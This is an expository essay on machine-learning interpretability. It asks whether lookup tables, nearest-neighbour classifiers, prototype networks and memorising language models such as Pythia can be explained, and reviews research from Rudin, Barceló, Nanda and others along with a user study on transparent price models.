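Few models explain their answers as faithfully as a lookup table does. Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of adding a separate explanation to a black box. Such an explanation can't be entirely faithful, because if it were, it would be equivalent to the model and we wouldn't need the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, beyond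 the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Nobody can make this kind of mistake about a lookup table, because the row that explains an answer is also the row that produced it.

A program that can't recognise a single new digit can still be interpretable in the sense used by Rudin and colleagues. In their view, an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide not to. Someone who sees only the table's 100% training accuracy might think it can recognise handwriting, but anyone who reads its search procedure will see at once that it can't.

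Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. These constraints differ from field to field. The definition is broad, since understandable predictions are enough to meet it. But they prefer models whose full calculations people can understand, such as small decision trees, at least for data like medical records. For images, they recommend networks that compare a new input with known examples.

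Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built such a network, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. Its first layers turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by a list of numbers. The network then compares these patches with 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. If d is the distance between a prototype and the closest patch in the photograph, the prototype's similarity score is

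log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The smaller the distance, the higher the score. To choose a species, the network adds up the scores, each multiplied by a weight. For one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, while the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

Training first adjusts the prototypes so that photographs of each species contain patches close to that species' prototypes and far from the others. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the same networks without prototypes. They stress that the network classifies a bird by comparing its photograph with the prototypes, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes after the decision. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026)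 also presents prototypes and nearest neighbours as ways of grounding a decision in similar cases.

ProtoPNet, which classifies birds using 2,000 stored image patches, is a better precedent for calling a nearest-neighbour classifier interpretable than for calling an exact table of 60,000 digits interpretable. ProtoPNet compares a new photograph with old ones, and learning that a bird's head resembles that of a known sparrow gives a person some evidence about the bird. The table makes no such comparison, because it only matches a picture with itself.

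### The case for no

Each row contains a picture and a label, but nothing that explains why the label fits the picture. If we replaced all 60,000 labels with random ones, every verdict above would stay the same. People could trace and correct each answer just as easily, even though there would no longer be any reason why one picture was labelled 7 and another 2. Tracing an answer to its source is useful, but it can't be the same as understanding why the answer is right.

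Prototype models have a milder form of this problem. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) give the example of a prototype showing part of a white pelican. A person comparing it with a similar patch can't tell whether the network responded to the white neck, the colour of the beak or its shape. To find out, Nauta and colleagues altered the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of a photograph and measured how far the similarity score fell. In one case, ProtoPNet gave a high score to two patches that people might call dissimilar because their colours differ. The test showed that the network had relied on texture, contrast and shape, and hardly at all on colour. This was sensible because the prototype came from a spotted catbird, but a person looking at the two patches could easily have missed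 it.

*This Looks Like Those* (2023), by Ma, Zhao and colleagues including Chen and Rudin, later tried to reduce the ambiguity by illustrating each prototype with several patches instead of one, so that people can look for what the patches share, such as a shade of blue. An exact table has no ambiguity about similarity, since two images either match or don't. But it doesn't show what the rows with the label 7 have in common, and if the labels are random, they have nothing in common.

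The row that produced an answer may not be the best example to show someone. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites earlier research in which examples near the boundary between two classes were often more informative than those closest to the input. Someone who wants to know where 4s end and 9s begin needs to see a 4 that is almost a 9. The table probably contains such examples, but tracing an answer to its row will not find them.

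### Nearest neighbours

Turning the program into a k-nearest-neighbour classifier would let it classify new images. This classifier stores the same 47 million numbers but bases its answer on the k most similar rows instead of an identical one.

This makes the program more useful but harder to work through by hand. Measuring the distance from the new image to every row takes about 47 million subtractions per prediction, which at one per second is again 544 days. An index can shorten the search, but then a person has to follow the index as well. A nearest-neighbour classifier of this size therefore fails both versions of simulatability, while the exact table passes one.

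In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) include nearest neighbours among the 16 interpretable methods they compare on 216 datasets. They classify it as algorithmically transparent, not simulatable, because the stored examples fully determine each prediction. By "algorithmically transparent" they mean that the calculation can be inspected from input to output, whereas Lipton uses the term for a property of the training procedure. They are right that people could in principle understand the classifier's behaviour on the whole dataset by examining the stored examples, but this would be impractical with 60,000 images.

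*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual view of k-nearest-neighbour classifiers as self-interpretable is too simple. Showing someone the nearest rows helps only if they can understand a row, and a row may have hundreds or thousands of features whose relative importance is unclear. This objection is much weaker for images of digits, whose 784 pixels people take in at a glance, than for rows of 784 blood measurements.

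Barceló and colleagues therefore study explanations in terms of features. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values in the input guarantee its label, whatever values the other features take. A counterfactual is an input with a different label, preferably as close to the original as possible.

One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1, and stored data covering all eight combinations. The inputs 011, 101 and 111 are positive and the other five are negative. One sufficient reason for 000 being negative is that its third feature is 0, because every input ending in 0 is negative. Another is that its first two features are both 0. Both reasons are minimal, since neither contains a superfluous feature, but the first is also the smallest possible. Neither reason can be read from a single row, so we find them by comparing rows.

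In the exact-match table of digits, the only sufficient reason for a stored 7 is usually the full set of 784 pixels, since changing any of them breaks the match. Barceló and colleagues note that the full set of features is always a sufficient reason, but a very uninformative one. Nearest-neighbour classifiers allow much better explanations. In a black-and-white version of MNIST restricted to 4s and 9s, they took a new image that the classifier correctly labelled 4 and found that changing 13 pixels would change the label to 9. Those pixels corresponded to structural differences between the two digits, a kind of reason the exact-match table doesn't provide.

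Such explanations can be hard to compute, even though the whole model is visible. In the table below, "fast" means the time needed grows only as a power of the size of the data, for any fixed odd k. "Hard" means that, in the worst case, the time needed by every known method grows faster than any power of the size of the data.

| Distance between images | Closest counterfactual | A minimal sufficient reason | The smallest sufficient reason |
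|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | fast | fast | hard |
| Sum of absolute differences | hard | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | hard |
| Number of differing pixels, in black and white | hard | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | hard |

Straight-line distance is easier because the points equally far from two stored images form a flat surface. The region nearest to a given stored image therefore has flat sides, and standard optimisation methods can find the closest point in it. For k = 1, we can do this for each stored image with a different label and keep the closest point overall. The other two distances don't produce flat boundaries.

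Smallest sufficient reasons are hard to find under every distance that Barceló and colleagues consider. Their proof uses the classic puzzle of choosing as few junctions as possible on a road map so that every road has a chosen junction at one or both ends. They turn each junction into a feature and each road into a negative row, with a 1 for the junctions at its two ends and 0 elsewhere. For each negative row they add two positive rows, each with a different one of the two 1s changed to 0. An input of all zeros is then positive. Fixing some of its features at 0 guarantees that label exactly when the corresponding junctions touch every road. A fast way to find the smallest sufficient reason would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a fast way to solve it.

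These are worst cases, and the problems can be easier in practice. On a 2020 laptop, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points in under two minutes, including for some of the hard problems. The full MNIST table is much larger. One of their methods needs a constraint for every pair of a positive and a negative row, which for one digit against the other nine means about 6,000 × 54,000, or 324 million constraints.

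*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) proposes an explanation that is easier to compute. For each feature, it takes the average difference between the input and nearby rows with other labels, and subtracts the average difference from nearby rows with the predicted label. For example, if an image classified as a 4 differs at some pixel from nearby 4s by 10 grey levels and from nearby 9s by 200, that pixel scores 190 in favour of 4, before rescaling. If both differences are 10, the pixel scores 0. Unlike a sufficient reason, a high score doesn't guarantee that the label would stay the same if other pixels changed.

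### Explaining the program and explaining the label

Much of the disagreement about the table comes from confusing two questions. The first is why the program printed 7, and the reason is that row 31,208, say, contains this image and the label 7. The second is why the image is a 7, which the table doesn't show. Rudin makes a related distinction, that explaining a model means explaining how the model works rather than how the world works. If we accept this, the missing connection between picture and label limits what we can learn about handwriting from the table, but it isn't a failure of interpretability.

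*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what the network computes at each layer. Under the paper's definition, a mechanistic explanation must also be about the model itself, refer to real parts of it, describe an unbroken chain of causes, and be falsifiable.

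They wrote these conditions for neural networks, but we can apply them to the table. The description "Find the row with these pixels and print its label" meets all of them. The rows are real parts of the program, the description leaves out no important step, and it makes predictions that could turn out false. For example, if we change the label in row 31,208 from 7 to 2, the answer should change for that image and for no other. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) regard this kind of control as a main virtue of mechanistic explanations, because knowing which parts produce a behaviour shows how to change it. By these standards, it is hard to think of a more interpretable program than the exact table.

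Ayonrinde and Jaburi also have a more demanding idea of what interpretability is for. They think that researchers who explain networks want to know how those networks generalise, and they tie understanding to finding regularities that allow a shorter description. The exact table doesn't generalise, so it has no such regularities to explain. They acknowledge that a network may simply have memorised some of its answers, and that a faithful account of its internals may then be uninteresting. The table is an extreme case, because its mechanism is completely clear but knowing it hardly helps anyone understand the data.

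Unlike a lookup table, a nearest-neighbour classifier generalises to new images. Its search procedure explains how it reaches each answer, but not why the answers are usually right. With handwritten digits, they are usually right because images with similar pixels tend to show the same digit. That is a fact about handwriting rather than about the program, which would do no better than chance on new images if the labels were random.

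### Different people, different purposes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that no explanation is best for everyone, because the best one depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to do. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that the right level of description for controlling a network's outputs may be the wrong one for understanding how it generalises. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether the table is interpretable without specifying for whom.

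A lookup-table classifier could store a bank's past decisions on 60,000 loan applications. An engineer looking for a data-entry error would need only the relevant row. An auditor who suspects discrimination could count every refusal in each group without understanding the table as a whole. A researcher who wants to know what makes people repay their loans would get nothing from the classifier beyond the raw data.

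An applicant whom the bank has refused is in the worst position. The bank can truthfully tell her that her application matches row 31,208, which records a refusal. Lipton discusses proposals in European law that would give people like her a right to an explanation and a way to contest the decision. He thinks a useful explanation would have to offer clear reasoning based on falsifiable claims, and some natural way of challenging them. She can check whether the bank copied her details correctly, but the table contains no reasoning for her to challenge.

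## Is a memorising network harder to interpret than the table it reproduces?

A table of athletes and their sports is easy to read and correct. A language model trained on enough text can give the same answers, but nobody wrote its entries, and it isn't obvious where they are. In *Fact Finding*, a Google DeepMind team (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) tried to find out how one such model looks up an athlete's sport. They did not find the mechanism, and came to suspect that for pure memorisation there is little to find beyond the table itself.

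### Five layers that look up a sport

The model, Pythia 2.8B, is a transformer with 2.8 billion weights. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of 2,560 numbers, and every layer updates the list by adding to those numbers. Attention layers copy information from one token to another, while MLP layers work on one token at a time.

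Google DeepMind's team started with several thousand athletes from the database Wikidata. They gave the model one example about golf and then a sentence to complete, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Some lucky guesses probably got in, since random guesses among three sports would be right about a third of the time, though the 50% threshold excludes the less confident ones.

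The team then stripped away as much of the network as they could without losing the answers.

| Version of the network | Correct sports, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Complete | 100 (by selection) |
| A fixed weighted sum for each sport replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98 |
| Also without the rest of the sentence, and without attention from layer 2 on | up to 94 |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85 |

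Five MLP layers remain, numbered 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total. For a two-token name, their input is roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the first name and one for the surname. The answer can be computed from their output with one weighted sum per sport. The lookup therefore happens almost entirely inside these five layers.

A weighted sum of the two names could not do the job alone. Suppose the score for basketball were just a number for the first name plus a number for the surname. Then

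score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four numbers. Jordan and Duncan both play basketball, so both should score above the threshold. But then at least one of the invented names must score above it too. To avoid this, the network has to respond to the combination of names. A single ReLU neuron can do so by computing max(0, M + J − 1), where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan. It outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. Programmers call this operation an AND. Pythia's neurons use a smoother function than the ReLU, but they can approximate it.

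### Two hypotheses

A network with one AND neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret but would waste neurons. Google DeepMind's team first hypothesised a compressed version, single-step detokenisation, in which each neuron performs the AND for many names, each name activates its own set of neurons, and those neurons directly output everything the model has stored about that person. The team tested three consequences of this hypothesis.

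Performance dropped significantly when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers, especially when the cut connection started at layer 2. This suggests that the five layers use one another's results, which they should not have to do if every neuron works directly from the name.

The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan, including his team, his shirt number and his film *Space Jam*. They disabled each neuron in turn and measured how much this impaired the model's recall of each fact. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The only moderate correlation was between the effects on his NBA draft year and on the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both are years.

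The last test checked whether the neurons that feed the final readout perform the AND themselves. The team calculated each neuron's non-linear excess by taking its output for the full name, subtracting both its average output for names that share only the surname and its average for names that share only the first name, and then adding its average for names that share neither.

| Hypothetical neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Excess |
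|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A positive excess can come from the neuron's own function or from earlier neurons that have already combined the names. If these neurons performed the AND themselves, their own function would produce all of the excess, but the median share it produced was about 23%. The team warns against relying heavily on this test, which involved many subjective choices, but all three results count against the hypothesis, and they consider it false.

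Their other hypothesis was called hash and lookup. A hash function scrambles its input so that even similar inputs get unrelated outputs. The first few layers might do this to names, so that "Michael Jordan" ends up no closer to "Michael Smith" than to any other name. A later neuron could then respond to an arbitrary set of names, such as those of all baseball players, without responding to mixtures of those names.

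A pure hash would contain no usable information about sports. The team trained a simple classifier to read the sport from each layer's activations, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure hashing would have kept it at chance through the hashing layers and then made it jump. The layers also gave stronger outputs for real athletes than for invented combinations of their names from the start, although a pure hash would treat the two alike. However, most of the layers did break up the additive structure of the names, going 60% to 70% of the way towards removing it.

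The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But in ordinary text, it also responds to "External" in "External Links" and "goal" in "goalkeeping".

One experiment with this neuron shows how hard the remaining hypotheses are to test. For each athlete, the team removed every part of the activations that a weighted sum of the other athletes' activations could reproduce. The baseball neuron still picked out baseball players from what was left about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This could mean that the neuron recognises individuals, but the same result could occur if every baseball player's activations consist of a shared "baseball" part and a lot of individual noise.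 The noise would prevent the subtraction from removing all of the shared part, so the neuron would still score above chance without recognising anyone.

The strict version of the hash and lookup hypothesis is false, and the team could neither confirm nor refute a looser version. They gave up after six or seven person-months. Each time they refuted a hypothesis, the evidence didn't yet exclude similar hypotheses, which were often harder to test.

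Memorisation is hard to study in Pythia because the same neurons serve many purposes, and 1,500 athletes are too few to work out what 50,000 neurons do. The team therefore also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, a task where they knew the whole dataset. These networks were no easier to interpret. The team left these experiments out of the published series because the results were uniformly negative, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the experiments were.

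### An argument that only the table is there

Google DeepMind's team then gave a general reason why such searches should fail. Their argument relies on a distinction between microfeatures, such as "is LeBron James", and macrofeatures, such as "first name is George". They compare this to the difference between describing a gas by the position and velocity of every molecule and describing it by its temperature and pressure. A macrofeature is relevant to a task if it helps determine the right answer. The argument concerns circuits, which explain a network as a graph of simple operations on quantities that people can interpret.

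1. In a pure memorisation task, seen examples don't help with new ones, apart from showing how common each label is.
2. If the inputs had a relevant macrofeature, examples that share it would help with new ones. A pure memorisation task therefore has no relevant macrofeatures.
3. Any intermediate state of a network that solves the task must then represent either irrelevant macrofeatures or some combination of microfeatures.
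4. Irrelevant macrofeatures don't determine the answer, so they can't explain how the network reaches it.
5. A combination of microfeatures has no meaning beyond the list of examples and their weights.
6. A circuit account needs meaningful intermediate states that lead to the answer. A pure memorisation task therefore has no circuit account, except the one that writes out the whole table.

Pythia contains states of the kind described in premise 4. For example, "first name is George" remains readable after all five layers, because each layer only adds to the running list, but knowing that someone is named George helps little in predicting whether they play baseball.

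The premises need an exception for "plays basketball", a macrofeature that predicts the label perfectly because it is the label. The team excludes it because the network has it only after the lookup. Halfway through the lookup, however, the network already has an approximate version of it, which is why the simple classifier became steadily more accurate from layer to layer. These approximate versions show how far the lookup has progressed, but not how the network computed them.

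### A neuron that outputs 3 on LeBron James

The team's example for premise 5 is a neuron that outputs 3 on LeBron James, 1 on Aaron Judge, and so on through the dataset. We can write it as

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …

For LeBron James, the first microfeature is 1 and the others are 0, so the formula gives 3. For Aaron Judge, it gives 1. Each neuron is thus a small lookup table, and the network's final score is a weighted sum of these tables. For example, suppose there are four athletes and three neurons with outputs A, B and C, the score is A + B − C, and a positive score means basketball.

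| Athlete | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Score | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | basketball |
| Aaron Judge | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | baseball |
| George Brett | 2 | 1 | 4 | −1 | baseball |

All four answers are right because training produced columns that add up to the right signs, but none of the neurons represents anything in particular. Neuron A responds most to one basketball player, less to the two baseball players, and not at all to the other basketball player.

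This reading is exact for any network whatsoever on a finite dataset. If g is the output of some neuron and x₁, …, xₙ are the examples, then

g(x) = g(x₁)·[x = x₁] + g(x₂)·[x = x₂] + … + g(xₙ)·[x = xₙ]

where each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For any example in the dataset, exactly one bracket is 1, and the formula returns the neuron's output on that example. The proof uses nothing about neurons, training or memorisation. It works equally well for a network that has learned to recognise handwriting, as long as we only consider, say, the 70,000 images in MNIST.

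A reading that fits every network can't show that a particular network memorises. But in a network that generalises, many of these tables also have a shorter description. For example, a neuron's outputs on 70,000 images may all follow from the fact that it responds to a vertical edge on the left. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis (2026)* gives examples from a subject-verb agreement task, in which a model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". At the word "secretaries", the neurons that matter mostly encode whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, they encode which form the verb should take. The team claims that no such shorter description exists in pure memorisation.

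A table of every neuron's effect on every athlete, with one column per neuron, has 75 million numbers for 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, while the original table has 1,500 entries. That is still fewer than the roughly 256 million weights in the five layers, since each neuron has 2,560 input weights and as many output weights. The table of effects also leaves out how the layers interact. If we delete neuron C above, we can subtract its column and predict that the network will assign all four athletes to basketball. If we delete a neuron in layer 2 of Pythia, the columns of neurons in later layers change, and we need the weights to work out how.

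Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, looks for a way to test whether a network is performing lookup. When a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights, we can read the same arithmetic in two ways. Each output can be seen as a pattern the layer detects across many inputs, or each input can be seen as a trigger that retrieves a stored row of outputs, so that the feature "Michael Jordan" retrieves "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". To separate the two readings, Beckmann proposes dividing the largest weight leading into an output feature by the sum of all the weights leading into it, ignoring their signs. Weights of 9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.9, which suggests recall, while four equal weights give 0.25, which suggests combination.

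Nobody has yet tested this ratio on a trained model, and it gives the wrong result for the athletes. Suppose a network has a separate feature for each of 500 basketball players, and each feature feeds "plays basketball" with the same weight. The ratio is then 1/500, so a pure lookup counts as combination. A version that considered only the features active on a given input would avoid this, because only one player's feature is active at a time.

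### Neurons for single entries

Premise 5 is the easiest to challenge. A combination of microfeatures that is 1 for LeBron James and 0 for everyone else is meaningful, even though it is useless for anyone else. A hand-written network with one detector per image has only neurons of this kind, and the data-point features in small trained networks are similar. Nanda and colleagues accept that a network with one neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret, but they see no reason why training should produce one when denser arrangements are more efficient. Premise 5 is therefore partly a prediction about what training does.

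In at least one later model, the prediction looks too strong. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven language models for neurons devoted to a single person, place or other entity. They prompted each model with phrases such as "The role of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", and scored every neuron by

(average activation)² / (standard deviation of the activation)

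after rescaling activations to what is normal for that neuron. A neuron that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1 scores 100, while one that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The highest score thus goes to a neuron that responds strongly to the name whatever the question.

In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the 200 entities. Yona and colleagues multiplied the activation of the neuron they had found for Barack Obama by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. The neurons they had found passed this kind of test for 131 of the 200 entities.

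They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and activating the entity's neuron at that position. They used 109 questions for which the model, when given the name, had the right answer among its top five guesses. The right answer was among the top five 63.3% of the time with the entity's own neuron active, and 1.8% of the time with another entity's neuron active. Misspellings of Obama's name and versions of "Paris" in other languages mostly led to the same neuron as the standard name.

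These neurons look much like row labels in a table. But the strongest suppression result comes from reversing a neuron's output, which is more drastic than deleting it, so it shows that the neuron can block recall but doesn't show that recall normally depends on it alone. Yona and colleagues also chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may overstate the results. Some neurons correspond to more than one entity. For example, Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The causal effects were much weaker in other model families. The 200 entities are also very popular, and a neuron reserved for Obama is more useful to a model than one reserved for a little-known baseball player.

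Even where a single neuron identifies the row, Yona and colleagues describe that neuron as an access point to facts spread over other parts of the network. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, measured how widely facts are spread. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to complete sentences such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". At the position of the name, they passed Merkel's activations through only some of the layers and gave the skipped layers Bill Gates's activations instead. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact. They skipped as many layers as possible, leaving a path from which they could remove nothing more.

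| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps in the path, counting the initial embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Facts whose path skips at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different path that also works | 80.1% | 82.7% |

The result supports the Google DeepMind team's finding that the layers build on one another and that no single layer contains the fact. It also complicates that finding, because most facts had a backup path through deeper layers. For about a third of the facts, even a mixture of the two paths worked. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the backup paths in normal operation. Their search skips layers greedily and doesn't try every combination, so there may be many more backup paths.

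Backup paths make a network much harder to correct than a table, where we can change one row without affecting the others. A commenter suggested to Nanda that his team could locate a fact by retraining the network to change it and seeing which weights moved. Nanda replied that this can't distinguish changing the original entry from adding a new one elsewhere that cancels it. He added that ROME, a well-known method for editing facts in language models, seems to insert "louder facts" that drown out the originals. Hochman and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best place to edit a fact was often not where other methods had located it. They suggest that an edit can succeed at any step the fact has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

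### Rules of thumb and coincidences

The argument applies only to pure memorisation. Memorisation with rules of thumb, as in forming English plurals, involves relevant macrofeatures, so it makes sense to look for them in the network. The team expects the exceptions to the rule to remain uninterpretable. The division between rule and exceptions is less clear in *Reason to Rote*, where small transformers stored exceptions partly by altering the rule's results.

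In some tasks, no rule connects the inputs to the answers, but a rule does connect the answers to each other. In the researchers' example, a dot's position doesn't determine its colour or shape, but blue dots are nearly always circles and red dots are nearly always crosses. Suppose there are 1,000 dots, half of each colour, and the shape matches the colour 95% of the time. Storing colours and shapes separately takes 2,000 bits. Storing the colours and which dots are exceptions takes about 1,290. A network that uses the second method has a meaningful intermediate state, "blue", which it uses to get "circle". Facts about people are often like this. Anyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball, so a model could look up the team and infer the sport.

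Another commenter proposed that networks might use mnemonics, as people do. For example, "VA==" stands for the letter T in base64, an encoding that writes data as ordinary characters. Someone could memorise this by noticing that "VA" and "T" make VAT, value added tax. If a network did the same, "value added tax" would be a readable intermediate state in a task with no general rule. Premise 4 would be false for that entry, because a feature irrelevant to the task as a whole can still determine one answer.

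When labels are random, chance correlations between features and labels can't save much storage. Suppose 100 athletes are called George and each has one of two labels at random. A typical split is about 55 to 45, and knowing it saves less than one bit of the 100 needed to store their labels. Recording which label is more common takes about as much storage as this saves. But gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most compact solution, and networks trained on random labels seem to use features the images share. Nobody seems to have looked systematically for mnemonics based on these correlations.

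### Explaining the organisation or the training

A network could also be understandable as a whole even if none of its parts means anything. Google DeepMind's team suggests that a memorising network might resemble bagging, which combines many unreliable classifiers into one reliable one. If 101 classifiers each choose between two labels and are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 98% of the time. In such a network, each neuron would make a weak guess at the label, and the output would be the sum of these guesses. We could then explain why deleting a few neurons does little harm, without giving any neuron a meaning.

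The evidence from Pythia is against the simplest version, in which the five layers all do the same thing in parallel. When a commenter raised this possibility, Nanda pointed out that cutting the connections between the layers breaks the lookup. The votes could still be independent within a layer, but the team doubts that such an account would be of much practical use, since it wouldn't show what the network is computing at any intermediate step.

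The team also suggests asking why a network gives an answer instead of how. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to an output. For a network trained only to memorise a table, the result is trivial, because the main cause of each answer is the matching row. The main cause may be less obvious for a language model, which memorises some passages while learning to predict text in general.

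Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, apply a related method to the Pythia models. They split each change in a model's error on a passage into contributions from the individual training examples. Each contribution is

−(sensitivity of the passage's error to the weights) × (size of the weight change) × cos θ

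where θ is the angle between the weight change the training example causes and the direction in which the passage's error rises or falls fastest, with signs chosen so that a positive cosine means the example reduces the error. They compared passages that the 1-billion-weight model could recite with others that it could not.

The cosine between a passage and the weight change caused by training on it distinguished the memorised passages. It averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for memorised passages with more than five copies in the training data, around 0.25 for those with at most five, and about 0.18 for passages the model had not memorised. Other training data also tended to push the model away from the frequently repeated passages, but had almost no average effect on the rare ones. This would explain why some passages need many copies to be memorised and others only a few.

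Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the weight changes at saved stages of training because Pythia's developers did not publish the full record. But they could still predict from the results, early in training, which passages the model would memorise, and they removed the memorised text from the final model by altering a small set of influential weights. Their explanation is therefore useful for controlling memorisation, although it doesn't describe how the weights turn the start of a passage into the rest of it.

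### Leaving the lookup unexplained

In an Alignment Forum reply to Nanda and colleagues, LawrenceC agrees that pure memorisation is a major reason for pessimism about explaining networks completely. LawrenceC's example is the canary string, a unique sequence of random characters that people insert in documents to detect whether a model has trained on them. Some models can repeat these strings, which have no macrofeatures. LawrenceC hopes that no interesting reasoning depends much on memory we can't interpret. We might still recognise the circuits that use facts for something dangerous, even if we never learn what all those facts are or how the model retrieves them.

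Every language model begins with a table that gives each token its own list of numbers, and researchers are happy to use that table without explaining its entries. Nanda and colleagues propose treating the early MLP layers as a larger table of this kind, with an entry for each known name. This loses little for athletes, because the name alone nearly determines what the layers produce.

Reasoning and memory may not separate so neatly elsewhere. When Merullo and colleagues removed memorised passages from a language model, it could still reason logically, as LawrenceC would hope, but it got worse at arithmetic. If the model was looking up sums, an explanation that leaves out the lookup would miss part of how it calculates.

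Nanda later called the project's results fairly negative. He still trusts its analysis of the overall route from name to sport, but he concluded that researchers should pursue other approaches to understanding what happens inside the MLP layers. One he mentions is the transcoder, a substitute for an MLP layer, trained to give similar outputs using features that are easier to interpret. The project also moved him away from the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks, although he had seen little work that built on the project.

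## Does size decide whether a memorising model is interpretable?

The Google DeepMind team failed to explain the part of Pythia that recalls athletes' sports, perhaps partly because it has about 50,000 neurons. The small networks they trained on random labels were no easier to explain, which suggests that size isn't the only difficulty.

The answer also depends on what we measure. The lookup table for MNIST is a large model, but a person can look up one label in an afternoon, and one sentence can explain how the search works. Lipton's two versions of simulatability cover the size of the model and the length of a single calculation. Much of the dispute about memorising networks is about how short an explanation can be while still being adequate.

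### Nine numbers

Even a small model can be too large to work through in one's head. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simpler version of the model used two features:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

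The other version added six more features, such as the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its prices. For typical apartments, both versions gave the same rounded price, so only the presentation differed.

In the first two experiments, participants also guessed what the model would predict. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed best. The eight-feature formula, with nine numbers, was already too long to help. Those who saw it guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula and had only ten examples to go by.

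Seeing a formula also made it harder to catch a bad prediction. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives 3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. This is far too high because the formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. Participants who saw a formula corrected this price less than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, where people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and in a fourth when a message warned them that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd layout.

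The participants were members of the public, and anyone with a calculator and some patience could work out either formula's output exactly. A much longer table might also be easier to use than the formulas, because looking up a row requires no arithmetic. Still, people who could see every part of a model predicted its output less accurately than people who could see none of it.

### A network with 432 weights

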